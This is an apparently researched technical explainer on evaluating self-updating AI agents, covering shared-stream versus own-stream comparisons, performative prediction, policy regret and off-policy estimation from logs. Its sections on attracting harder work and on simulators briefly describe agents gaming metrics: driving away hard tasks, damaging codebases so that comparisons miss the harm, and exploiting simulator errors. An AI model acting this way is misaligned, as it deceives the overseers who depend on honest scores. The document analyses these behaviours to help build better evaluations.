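Among the five strongest models on each task, differences between repeated runs of the same set-up were the largest source of variation in scores. Jin and colleagues trace some of these differences to habits that lasted for a whole run, such as sleeping too long or using up the budget early. So two copies that receive the same recording can still have very different experiences. A recording leaves out the agent's effect on the world. An alert in ReLiveGym can't move the market, which is realistic for one small trader but less so for a service with thousands of subscribers.

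### One shared stream or two separate ones

In a same-input comparison, both copies receive the same stream, regardless of which copy's actions produced it. In an own-stream comparison, each copy receives the stream its own actions produce. The two comparisons can rank the copies differently.

Suppose the data-analysis agent has updated itself for a month. The evaluator saves a copy, switches off its updates, and compares it with the copy frozen at the start. Each copy serves its own group of customers, and the two groups are similar. The updated copy is good at forecasts, so its customers bring it more of them, while the frozen copy's customers stick to simple totals. The evaluator then also gives each copy the other's requests. These are the average scores:

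| | Stream the frozen copy attracts | Stream the updated copy attracts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 60 | 48 |
| Updated copy | 66 | 58 |

Write S(a, b) for the score of copy a on the stream that copy b attracts, with F for frozen and U for updated. There are two same-input gains and one own-stream gain:

same-input gain on the frozen copy's stream = S(U, F) − S(F, F) = 66 − 60 = 6

same-input gain on the updated copy's stream = S(U, U) − S(F, U) = 58 − 48 = 10

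own-stream gain = S(U, U) − S(F, F) = 58 − 60 = −2

The updated copy outscores the frozen copy on both shared streams, but when each copy runs in its own world, the updated one scores 2 points lower. This is because the updated copy, though more skilled, gets harder work.

An evaluator might want to know how much of the −2 is due to skill and how much to the change in requests. One way to split it is to change the copy first. Replacing the frozen copy with the updated one on the frozen copy's stream adds 6 points, and then moving the updated copy to its own stream subtracts 8. The other way is to change the stream first. Moving the frozen copy to the updated copy's stream subtracts 12 points, and then replacing it with the updated copy adds 10. The total is −2 in both cases.

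The split is not unique because the extra skill is worth 4 points more on the harder stream, and those 4 points come from the skill and the stream together. Averaging the two splits gives 8 for the skill and −10 for the stream, but this is only a convention, like averaging the contributions of weights and memory in ENGRAM.

The separate figures are more useful because they describe what happens over time. Suppose the operator replaces the frozen copy with the updated one. The score rises from 60 to 66 at first, then falls to 58 as customers bring harder requests. A one-week trial might show a gain of 6 and a six-month trial a loss of 2, and both results would be correct. If the operator then restored the frozen copy, the score would drop to 48 before recovering to 60.

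The evaluator may have to estimate some of this table's scores from logs, because some requests refer to earlier answers and a copy can't sensibly handle follow-ups to work it never did. The table also depends on the updated copy having stopped learning. If it kept learning during the test, the scores of 66 and 58 would come from agents with different experience, and the difference between the scores would include what each agent had learned on its stream.

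### Is attracting harder work a fault?

The scores alone can't answer this, because the same four numbers fit very different situations.

In the example, customers bring harder requests because they trust the agent with them. Suppose each copy receives 100 requests, and a correct answer is worth $10 on the frozen copy's stream and $15 on the updated copy's. The frozen copy answers 60 correctly, worth $600, and the updated copy answers 58 correctly, worth $870. The updated copy then scores lower because it is doing harder, more valuable work. Customers would have done some of the harder forecasts anyway, by hand or with another tool, so the operator should also ask how they handled them before.

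But the agent itself might have made the requests harder. If it writes tangled code, its later jobs will include repairing that code. If 20 of its 58 successes are repairs to its own earlier mistakes, only 38 are new work. The lower score would then reflect real harm from the agent's earlier work, which a same-input comparison would miss because both copies would be working with the same tangled code.

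An agent can also raise its score by driving away hard tasks. Suppose the frozen copy scores 60 on its own stream and 75 on the updated copy's stream, while the updated copy scores 55 and 70 on those same streams. The updated copy is 5 points worse on each stream, but it scores 10 points higher when each copy is tested only on its own. Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits was a step toward this.

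Cursor Tab, another Cursor product, shows a milder version of this. It suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and it updates its weights using people's responses. Behdin and colleagues report that one update led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same and the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers benefited from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions, but the higher rate doesn't mean they received more useful ones.

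An evaluator therefore needs to record how many requests each copy receives, what they are worth and which of them result from the agent's own earlier work. The frozen copy can also provide a fixed measure of difficulty. Its score falls from 60 to 48 on the updated copy's stream, so those requests are harder, at least for the frozen copy.

### Markets that ignore the agent and markets that respond

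EvoPathBench, the trading benchmark for agents that update memory or skills, includes both kinds of world. In its exogenous layer, prices follow a path that the agent can't influence, so the agent's orders change only its own cash and holdings. In the endogenous layer, the agent trades in an auction against five opponents with fixed rules. One trades on estimates of the asset's underlying value, one follows trends, one bets against trends, one makes a market by offering to buy and sell, and one trades at random. If buyers outnumber sellers, the imbalance pushes up the current price and, with a fading effect, later prices. Another force pulls the price back towards the underlying value.

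Lin and colleagues describe a trade in the exogenous layer. An agent holding 20 units sees a price of 106.43, judges it too high and sells 4 units. It receives about 106.34 for each, after deducting half the gap between buying and selling prices and a small penalty for the size of the order. At the next step the price is 104.32, as it would have been without the sale, so a twin that sold nothing would face the same market. The sale left the agent about 8 currency units better off than if it had kept the 4 units.

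In the endogenous layer, the sale itself would push the price down, and the 16 units the agent still held would lose value. The agent would have caused part of any later fall. A twin that sold nothing would see different prices and might face a different decision at its next turn.

In both layers, the baseline goes through the same list of episodes as the updating agent. In the exogenous layer, both see the same prices. In the endogenous layer, both start each episode under the same conditions, but each agent's orders then affect the market it trades in. These effects on prices end with the episode, because every episode starts from its own recorded settings. The benchmark therefore tests how an agent copes with short-term reactions to its trades, but not whether months of trading would change the market.

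Comparing the gains in the two layers would show whether the updates still help when the market responds, but Lin and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their 50 repeated runs of SkillBoost on each of two episodes can't show this either, because both episodes were exogenous.

The learned skills suggest why the comparison matters. After five episodes in an exogenous market, where the agent's trades don't affect prices, SkillGrad had written a rule to reprice unfilled orders aggressively so that they go through at once. The rule's cost there is a slightly worse price on each trade. If prices responded to the agent's trades, frequent aggressive selling could also lower the price of everything it has left to sell.

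### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (2020) puts the four-score table into a general form. It deals with models whose predictions change the data they later meet, as when a navigation app predicts a clear road and sends so many drivers there that the road fills up. Write D(θ) for the data that arise when model θ is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ′) for the loss of model θ′ on a data point Z. The decoupled performative risk is the average loss of one model on the data that another brings about:

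DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], where Z comes from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data it brings about. It is performatively optimal if it does at least as well on its own data as any other model does on the data that other model brings about. If the two copies are the only options, the updated copy is stable because it beats the frozen copy by 58 to 48 on its own stream. But the frozen copy is optimal because it scores 60 on its own stream, while the updated copy scores only 58 on its own.

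An operator who always switches to whichever copy does better on the current requests will move from the frozen copy to the updated one and never move back, even though the score ends up 2 points lower. Similarly, repeated retraining on current data can settle on stable models that are far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

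Finding the optimal model is harder than finding a stable one because, as *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) explains, the available data generally contain no information about how another model would perform once in use. Data from the frozen copy's customers don't show what the updated copy's customers would ask for.

### External regret and policy regret

In this basic form of performative prediction, the data depend only on the current model. An agent's environment can also depend on what the agent did months ago. Online learning theory, which studies repeated decisions, allows for this.

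Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, consider a player that chooses an action Xₜ in each of T rounds and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The loss fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) can depend on every action so far. Theorists call whatever sets the losses the adversary, even if it isn't hostile, so a group of customers would count. The adversary is oblivious if the losses depend only on the current action, and adaptive if they can also depend on earlier ones. With bandit feedback, the player learns only the loss of the action it took, much as an operator sees only the scores of the copy in use.

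Regret compares the player's loss with that of the best single action y, repeated in every round. External regret, the standard measure, is

max over y of E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

Here the alternative action y faces a world that has reacted to the player's past actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari compare this to a player who secretly plays y while the adversary goes on reacting to the original actions. Policy regret lets the world react to the alternative instead:

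E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

External regret and policy regret are equal if the adversary is oblivious. If it is adaptive, they can differ in the same way as the same-input and own-stream comparisons. In this example, the loss is 100 minus the score, and the frozen copy is the only alternative to the updated one. On the updated copy's stream, the updated copy loses 42 and the frozen copy would lose 52, so the external regret is −10 points per task. On its own stream, the frozen copy loses 40, so the policy regret is +2 points per task.

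A player can achieve low external regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose that after one action, every action has a loss of 1 in the next round. A player that always chooses this action will have a loss of 1 in every round after the first, but its external regret will stop growing because every alternative has the same loss in those rounds. Similarly, an agent that damaged a codebase so badly that every copy of the agent failed on it would look no worse than its twin in a same-input comparison.

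### Why one early mistake rules out a guarantee

A useful guarantee would be that regret is sublinear: it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary.

One trap is enough for the proof. With two actions, any algorithm must play at least one of them with probability at least 1/2 in the first round, and the adversary makes that action the trap. The loss is 0 in round one. From round two onwards, it is always 1 if the player's first action was the trap and always 0 otherwise.

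Over 1,000 rounds, the player's expected loss is at least 999/2, or about 500. A player that always used the other action would lose nothing, so the policy regret is also at least about 500, and it doubles if the number of rounds doubles. The external regret is zero, because the current action makes no difference from round two onwards. Better feedback wouldn't help, since the player makes the decisive choice before it receives any.

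The guarantee holds again if past actions affect the loss for only a limited number of rounds. An adversary has a memory of m if the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari divide the rounds into blocks of length τ, with τ greater than m. An ordinary learning algorithm picks an action at the start of each block, repeats it throughout the block, and then treats the block's average loss as the loss from a single round.

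Only the first m rounds of a block can still reflect the previous action. After that, the losses are exactly those that the current action would have brought if the player had always used it. If the ordinary algorithm has external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, then the policy regret of the version with blocks is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term grows with block length because the algorithm gets fewer chances to learn. The second shrinks because there are fewer boundaries between blocks. The last covers any rounds left over at the end. For an algorithm whose external regret grows like √T, the best block length grows like T^(1/3) and the policy regret like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the blocks would be about 100 rounds long and the policy regret would be about 10,000, compared with an external regret of about 1,000.

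For some short-memory worlds, this slower rate is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014) prove this in *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* for a case in which a bad choice adds to the player's loss in both the current round and the next. If the player also learned what its loss would have been after every other sequence of actions, which Dekel and colleagues call counterfactual feedback, it could get back to √T against any adversary with a fixed, limited memory. A frozen twin running in its own world provides a small part of this feedback, because it shows what one other sequence of actions would have led to.

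### Low regret of one kind and high regret of the other

One might expect low policy regret to imply low external regret, since it seems the more demanding measure. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, show that it doesn't. Their example uses rewards instead of losses and depends on the player's last two actions:

- If the last two actions were the same and the player repeats them, it earns 1/2.
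- If the last two were the same and the player changes, it earns 1.
- If the last two were different, it earns 0 whatever it does.

Users might behave a little like this if they enjoyed an occasional change of style but lost patience with an agent that kept changing. The table shows the long-run averages for three ways of playing actions A and B:

| Sequence | Reward per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
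|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, … | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B, … | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A, A, B, B, … | 1/2 | −1/8 | 0 |

Always playing A earns as much as any constant choice, so its policy regret is zero. But its external regret is high, because switching to B in any round, with the history unchanged, would have earned 1 instead of 1/2. Alternating between A and B earns nothing, yet its external regret is zero because no single action could have earned anything after such a history.

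Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved a stronger result, that for some reward rules every sequence with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other. Playing in pairs is an exception under the exact rewards above, as the last row shows, but cutting the reward for a change from 1 to 0.9 removes that exception. A round worth 0 follows every change, so frequent changes would then average less than 1/2 per round, while rare changes would leave the external regret high.

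The conflict disappears in some less contrived settings. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also consider two players who each use a learning algorithm that has low external regret and is stable, meaning that changing the other player's last m actions has little effect on what the algorithm does next. Both players then have low policy regret too, because each would have faced nearly the same behavior from the other if it had acted differently. But this version of policy regret only replaces the last m actions, so the result doesn't cover small reactions that build up over a long time. For example, customers who change their habits slightly each week could still be bringing very different work after a year.

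### What the theorems mean for an evaluator

These theorems concern what a learning algorithm can guarantee in the worst case. They don't show that updating agents usually do badly or that policy regret is impossible to measure. In a simulator, an evaluator can start the same world twice and run one copy of the agent in each. A single pair of runs would reveal the first-round trap if only one copy fell into it. An operator in the real world can't make this comparison by returning to the first round.

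The theorems also compare the player with one repeated action, whereas a frozen agent chooses different actions for different tasks. We can still apply them by treating "use the frozen copy today" and "use the updated copy today" as the two actions. The result about blocks then suggests keeping each copy in use for much longer than its effects last. This also matters when companies split live traffic between two versions. If customers take five days to adjust, switching copies every day would mix the other copy's effects into every score. With 50-day blocks, only the first five days of each block would be affected. No block is long enough if the effects are permanent, as when customers have left or the agent has deleted data.

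An agent that succeeds in a same-input comparison may not succeed in an own-stream comparison. To infer the second result from the first, an evaluator needs evidence that the agent's actions have only small or short-lived effects on the world.

### Judging an agent from where it actually is

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure that doesn't require knowing how the whole history would have gone under another agent. They judge an agent in the situations it actually reached. At each time t, take the real history so far, hₜ, and compare two futures over the next H steps. In one the agent carries on as before, and in the other it makes a systematic change, or deviation, such as switching to a fixed policy. The deviation regret is the average difference over all starting points:

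(1/T) Σₜ (E[reward over the next H steps with the deviation, from hₜ] − E[reward over the next H steps without it, from hₜ])

In the full definition, later rewards can count for less. Using the frozen copy as the fixed policy means occasionally giving it the updating agent's whole situation, including the files, the customers and the unfinished work, and seeing how it does over, say, the next 20 tasks. The measure includes the effects of the frozen copy's actions over those 20 tasks, which external regret leaves out. It still takes everything that happened before the handover as given, whereas policy regret does not.

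Damage from long ago therefore barely affects the average. For example, suppose a player fell into the first-round trap, and there are 1,000 starting points and a horizon of 20 steps. Deviating from round one would have avoided 19 points of loss over the 20 steps, because the first round has no loss. Deviating from any later starting point would have avoided none, so the average is 0.019, while the policy regret is 999.

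Bowling and Elelimy accept this because real agents can't reset the world and try again. In a longer version of the paper, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) add that average reward also has a weakness. If an agent can reach places it can never leave, a high average may only mean that it was lucky to end up in a good one. Behdin and colleagues recommend deviation regret for agents in real use for similar reasons, since shutdowns, irreversible failures and departing users all prevent an agent from returning to earlier situations.

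Deviation regret can't rank agents, as Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge. An agent that handles a ruined codebase as well as anyone could may have lower deviation regret than one that works slightly carelessly in a tidy codebase, but few operators would prefer the first agent. Policy regret can rank agents because its standard of comparison doesn't depend on the agent under test. Deviation regret is better suited to checking whether a deployed agent is adapting well to its situation.

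An evaluator who can't copy that situation can still estimate deviation regret from the agent's own record if the agent chose its actions partly at random, with some chance of taking each action the alternative would have taken.

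## Estimating from a log what another copy would have done

Most operators keep logs of what their agents did. Using a log to evaluate another copy of the agent would be cheaper than running that copy, and safer if the copy might delete data or annoy customers. But a log records only the outcomes of actions the agent took. If the data-analysis agent answered a question with a chart and the user complained, the log doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a table.

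A user's reaction to a chart is direct evidence only about agents that would have made the same chart. By contrast, one set of labelled photos can test any image classifier, because a photo's correct label doesn't depend on the classifier's guess.

### Replaying a log to another agent

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, worked on this problem at Yahoo, whose front page highlighted one news article from a pool of about 20. Each log entry contained the user's characteristics, the article shown and whether the user clicked on it. To evaluate another program for choosing articles, called the candidate here, they replay the log to it:

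1. Give the candidate the next user's characteristics, but not the logged article or the click.
2. Ask which article it would show.
3. If its choice matches the logged article, keep the event. Count the click, if there was one, and let the candidate learn from the event.
4. If its choice doesn't match, discard the event and leave the candidate exactly as it was.

The estimate is the share of kept events in which the user clicked. It is unbiased if the events are independent draws from an unchanging population and the logging system chose each article uniformly at random.

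To see why, suppose there are K articles. Whichever one the candidate picks, the logging system had a 1/K chance of picking the same one, regardless of who the user was or what they would have clicked, so the kept events are a random sample of all events.

The argument also works for a candidate that learns. Its choice depends on the events it has already kept, but the logging system's next choice did not depend on those events, so the chance of a match is still 1/K. Any given event is therefore as likely to be the candidate's next experience under replay as in real use. By repeating this step, Li and colleagues prove that every possible history of kept events has the same probability under replay as in real use.

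With 10 actions and 100,000 logged events, about 10,000 remain. The standard deviation is only about 95, so an evaluator can predict the number well.

Random logging matters because otherwise the kept events can overrepresent some users. Suppose half of all users are sports fans, who click on a sports article 10% of the time, and the others click on it 2% of the time. A candidate that always shows the sports article would get clicks from 6% of users. If the logging system showed it to 90% of fans and 10% of other users, nine-tenths of the kept events would come from fans, and the replay estimate would be 9.2%.

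An evaluator who knows those probabilities can correct the error by also discarding eight of every nine matching events from fans. This returns the estimate to 6%, but leaves only a tenth of the log instead of half.

Independence between visits is harder to arrange. Even at Yahoo, people were probably less likely to click on an article they had already seen several times, so Li and colleagues counted consecutive views of one article by one user as a single visit. The dependence is much stronger for an agent whose users send follow-up requests.

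Li and colleagues also compared replay with live results. For a fixed choice of articles over ten days in 2009, the replayed and live click rates were very close each day. For learners, they compared the ratio of the replayed rate to the live rate, because Yahoo's staff sometimes forced an article onto the page, which affected live rates. The ratios for two simple learners rose and fell together over 16 days, with a fitted slope of 1.02. With a more personalised learner in place of one of these, the slope was 1.11 over 18 days. Replay was therefore a good guide to which learner was better, though perhaps not to small differences.

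An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in a single run. Li and colleagues give the example of a learner that uses one feature of the first user to choose permanently between an article that everyone clicks on and one that nobody does. Its average click rate is 50%, but every run gives 100% or 0%, however long the log. Results for three ordinary algorithms varied much less. Across 100 replays on random halves of a log of over 4 million visits, each algorithm's standard deviation was between 1% and 2.5% of its average.

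### Why replay gives a learner too little experience

A learner that keeps 10,000 of 100,000 logged events gets a tenth of the experience it would have had live. Replay correctly estimates how it performs over its first 10,000 events, but the evaluator may want to know how it would have performed over all 100,000.

A frozen twin's expected score is the same after any number of events, so ending replay early doesn't bias it. Ending early does bias the estimate of how much the updating agent gains over the twin. Suppose that gain rises steadily from 0 to 10 points over 100,000 events, for an average of 5. If replay ends after 10,000 events, the gain has reached only 1 point, and the estimated average is 0.5. Replay would understate gradual harm from updates in the same way.

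A log ten times as long would solve the problem only if the world didn't change. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014) point out in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* that news articles last between a few hours and two days, so a longer log mostly adds events about other articles. They compare replay to running the learner in a world where time passes K times faster. Replay therefore favours simple methods that learn quickly over better ones that need more data. They think this bias is the most likely reason why an algorithm that ignored users' characteristics won a contest scored by replay on Yahoo's data.

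Nicol and colleagues' remedy uses the bootstrap, a statistical method that draws new samples from existing data. From a log of 100,000 events with 10 actions, the evaluator draws a million events at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Replaying this larger log leaves about 100,000 matches, which is the right amount of experience. The evaluator repeats the process several times and averages the results. Each original event appears about ten times in the larger log, so a learner might memorise it. Nicol and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the users' characteristics each time.

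This gives up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate. Resampling doesn't create new information either, and a candidate that always made the same choice for the same user would see the same 10,000 events about ten times each. The method also assumes that the world stayed the same while the log was recorded. To test it on Yahoo's data, Nicol and colleagues cut the log into about 630 portions, each with a fixed pool of articles. The estimates were more accurate than those from ordinary replay, although the reference values used to judge accuracy also came from replay, using more of the data. For a language-model agent, an evaluator would also need a way to vary written requests without changing what they ask for.

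### Tasks with several steps

In the Yahoo problem, choosing an article doesn't affect which user comes next. Most agent tasks have several steps, and each action affects the situation at the next one. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016) extend replay to such tasks in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They assume that the evaluator can describe each situation by a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next. The evaluator can then join steps from different episodes, as long as each step ends in the state where the next begins.

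Write p(a|s) for the logging agent's probability of taking action a in state s, and q(a|s) for the candidate's. Mandel and colleagues call their main method per-state rejection sampling:

1. Sort the logged steps into piles by starting state, and shuffle each pile.
2. In the current state s, find M, the largest value of q(a|s)/p(a|s) for any action.
3. Take a step from the pile for s. Keep it with probability q(a|s)/(M·p(a|s)). Otherwise, discard it and take another.
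4. After keeping a step, let the candidate learn from it, and move to the state that followed it in the log.
5. Stop when the pile for the current state is empty.

For example, suppose the logging agent chose each of three actions a third of the time, and the candidate would choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Then M is 0.6 ÷ ⅓ = 1.8. The evaluator keeps every step with the first action, half of those with the second and a sixth of those with the third, so the kept steps have the candidate's 60:30:10 mix.

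Abandoning an episode when a pile runs out and starting a new one gives the wrong result, as Mandel and colleagues explain. Suppose half of all episodes lead to a state where the logging agent almost never did what the candidate would do. The pile for that state soon runs out of usable steps. If the evaluator kept restarting, nearly all the completed episodes would avoid that state, although the candidate would reach it half the time in real use.

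Stopping avoids this error but can bias averages over several runs. This can happen with Mandel and colleagues' second method, which sorts steps by action as well as state and doesn't need the logging agent's probabilities. Suppose a log has 99 episodes in which the agent queried a database and one in which it asked the user, while the candidate does each half the time. A run ends when the candidate tries to ask the user a second time. Only about 1% of runs would complete ten episodes, and in those runs the candidate would ask the user 9% of the time instead of 50%. If querying the database earns a higher score, the average for the tenth episode will be too high. Evaluators can limit this bias by reporting results only up to a length that most runs reach.

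Logs also run out quickly. Mandel and colleagues used data from 11,550 players of a game that teaches fractions. The system chose among 11 settings at each decision. With four decisions per player and a candidate that chose partly at random, per-state rejection sampling simulated an average of only 174 players before it stopped. A third method, which accepts or rejects whole episodes and doesn't require defined states, reached 261.

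If every situation is slightly different, each pile of logged steps contains only one step. Tang, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning*, tried to solve this by training a network to group similar situations. They tested it on a 25-square grid where the agent saw exact coordinates that almost never repeated. A million logged steps were enough to simulate about 80,000 steps of learning, and the agent's progress in the simulation was close to its progress in the real grid. But the network sometimes grouped squares that weren't next to each other, so the simulated agent could jump across the grid. For a language-model agent, the situation may include a long conversation, a memory and a folder of files, and a grouping mistake could hide a difference that matters.

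### Importance weights over long tasks

If the evaluator can't join steps from different episodes, it has to compare whole runs, and exact matches become extremely rare. If the candidate has a one-in-ten chance of matching the logged action at each of 20 steps, it matches the whole run with probability 10⁻²⁰. Even a log of a billion runs would almost certainly contain no match.

Importance weighting keeps all the runs but counts some more than others. Each run's weight is the candidate's probability of taking the logged actions divided by the logging agent's probability of taking them. If hₜ is the history before step t, then

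w = [q(a₁|h₁)/p(a₁|h₁)] × [q(a₂|h₂)/p(a₂|h₂)] × … × [q(a_T|h_T)/p(a_T|h_T)]

The evaluator multiplies each run's score by its weight and averages the results. The evaluator doesn't need to know how likely users and tools were to respond as they did, because those probabilities are the same for both agents, so they cancel out.

Suppose an agent asks a clarifying question in 80% of tasks and succeeds in half of those. In the other 20%, it goes straight to work and succeeds in 70% of them. To estimate the success rate of a candidate that would ask in only 40% of tasks, we weight the first group by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the second by 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.7 = 0.62, which is the rate the candidate would achieve if its questions and its work were as good as the logged agent's.

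Small differences between the agents build up over a long task. Suppose the logging agent chooses evenly between two actions at every step, while the candidate chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, so the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. Dividing the number of runs by the average squared weight gives roughly the number of equally weighted runs they are equivalent to. By this measure, 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 4,600 for 20-step tasks and about four for 200-step tasks.

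If the candidate would take an action that the logging agent never took, reweighting the log cannot recover that action's outcome. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) calls this deficient support.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent's action is a piece of text, such as a command, a query or a reply, and there are too many possible texts for a log to cover. Two copies might write equivalent database queries differently. The evaluator often doesn't know the logged text's probability, because the provider doesn't reveal it or has since deleted the model.

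Even where both probabilities are available, an updated copy can differ enormously from the original over a whole run. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2026) compared a model with a version whose weights had been trained by reinforcement learning. On tasks in a computer terminal, the trained model's individual actions were only slightly less likely under the original model than the original's own actions. But over the trained model's successful runs, including the reasoning it wrote, the ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 10⁹⁹ (a natural logarithm of about 228). Logs from the original model would almost never contain such a run.

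*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested importance weighting on agents that answered questions, did science experiments in a text simulation, carried out household tasks and shopped online. The ratios spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Even though the test used the logging model's actual probabilities, the average rank correlation between estimated and real scores across six comparisons was −0.61, so the estimates tended to put the agents in the wrong order. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common way to stabilise the estimate, raised the correlation to 0.48, but on long tasks a single run had almost all the weight.

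An evaluator can make matches more common by describing actions more coarsely. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes each of a coach's replies only by its tool and writing style. It estimates the logging system's probabilities with a fitted model, caps the weights at 50 and evaluates each turn separately. This can help an evaluator choose a style, but it treats a helpful reply and an unhelpful one as the same action if they share a tool and style. The paper also doesn't claim that the method gives an unbiased estimate of long-term results.

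To compare whole runs, evaluators usually need something besides the log:

| Method | What it takes from the log | What it adds | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring single steps | The history before each step | A score for each copy's next action | Ignores how each copy would continue |
| Learned simulator | Examples of how users and tools respond | Predicted responses to new actions | Prediction errors, especially for unfamiliar actions |
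| Restored environment | A saved state and the history that led to it | Real responses from that point on | Anything missing from the saved state |

### Scoring single steps

The method that takes the fewest resources is to give both copies the same logged history, have each produce its next action and score the two actions. The evaluator then moves to another logged history, so neither copy's action affects what that copy sees next.

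Zhu and colleagues show that this can be misleading. They compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, on a programming task and a game about crossing a frozen lake. They drew situations equally from both models' runs and sampled 16 actions from each model in each situation. The trained model's actions were better in only 46.8% of situations in the programming task and 42.8% in the game. Yet the trained model did better over whole runs when the models had enough turns.

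Much of the trained model's advantage came from recovering after mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action just before the test, the model chose the better next action in 67.3% of situations in the programming task and 65.7% in the game. An evaluator who scored steps mainly from runs with few mistakes would miss this.

The scoring rule can add to the problem. In the game, the score for an action assumed perfect play afterwards, so a risky move scored well if a perfect player could avoid the danger. An agent that will make more mistakes may do better with a safer move.

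Single-step scores are more useful when there is little time to recover. When few turns were allowed, the trained model's advantage across whole runs shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

### Simulating users and tools

A simulator trained on the log can predict what happens after actions the log doesn't contain, so the other copy can carry out a whole task in simulation. Liu and colleagues built one for the four kinds of task on which importance weighting had failed. After each action, the simulator generates a compressed representation of what the agent would see next, and the agent chooses its next action. Simulated scores had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with real scores, and the lowest of the six comparisons was 0.67.

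This was a fairly easy test of ranking. In five of the comparisons, the evaluators made five versions of a single agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. The simulator mostly had to rank versions with more random actions lower, whereas an updating agent and its twin may differ by only a few points. With only five versions, the correlations are also imprecise, and in one comparison the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Even a correct ranking doesn't show the size of a gain.

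The small errors a simulator makes at each step can accumulate. Tang and colleagues trained a learner in a simulator built from about 135,000 logged steps in a small grid. The learner's progress began to differ from its progress in the real grid after about 20,000 steps. In a test by Mandel and colleagues, a simulator built from 100 logged steps made a learner seem to improve much faster than it really did. Per-state rejection sampling was more accurate on the same log and stopped when it ran out of data.

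Simulators may be particularly unreliable for comparing an updating agent with its frozen twin. If the log comes from the twin, the simulator has the least data on what the updated copy does differently. An agent that keeps learning inside the simulator could also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, for example by giving long answers because simulated users never complain about them.

### Restoring the environment

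If the operator saved the agent's environment during the logged run, an evaluator can restore it and let the other copy continue from there, with real tools responding to its actions. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which studies teams of agents that communicate through text, this method is exact only if the saved record contains everything that affects what happens next. If it does, only chance variation remains, which the evaluator can reduce by repeating the run.

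DEAL restores a task's original files in this way before its extra attempts. To compare copies partway through a task, the evaluator also needs the agent's context, which is the text the agent could see at that moment. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, saves the files and the context together after every turn. Each branch writes to its own copy of the files, so branches can't affect each other. SPROUT doesn't save the memory of running programs, so anything that exists only in a running program is lost.

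Databases, like files, have to be restored together with the programs that use them. In an example from *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), copying only the database leaves a connected Python program with outdated information about the database's tables, while copying only the program exposes each branch to the other's changes to the database.

Some systems for undoing an agent's actions are designed to keep its context. *Planarian* (2026) restores the environment but lets the agent remember its failed attempts, which helps it finish the task. In an evaluation, those memories would give the second attempt an unfair advantage, so the evaluator should restore the context as well.

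*RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) used restored environments to measure how much time a checkpoint saves after a crash. On 12 software tasks, the researchers ran a coding agent to the point of failure, then restarted it with and without a particular checkpoint. In the log, the work protected by a second checkpoint had taken an average of 41.8 seconds, but agents that had to redo that work finished about a second sooner on average than those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent didn't repeat its logged actions when it restarted, so their duration was a poor guide to how long the new run would take.

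Akewar and Ranjan ran each comparison twice to allow for chance. In 5 of the 24 comparisons, a different restart was faster the second time, so Akewar and Ranjan ran those comparisons a third time. Tools that can start many copies from one checkpoint make such repeats easier. DeltaBox, a sandbox system built by Dong and colleagues, can do this from the middle of a run.

Like deviation regret, a comparison that starts partway through a task takes everything before the handover as given. When Zhu and colleagues let both models continue from identical situations just after an error, the trained model succeeded in 38.5% of programming runs and the original in 22.9%. This measures how well each model recovers from errors that the researchers inserted, but either model might make those errors at a different rate on its own. To measure the whole difference between two copies, an evaluator has to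 start both at the beginning of the task.

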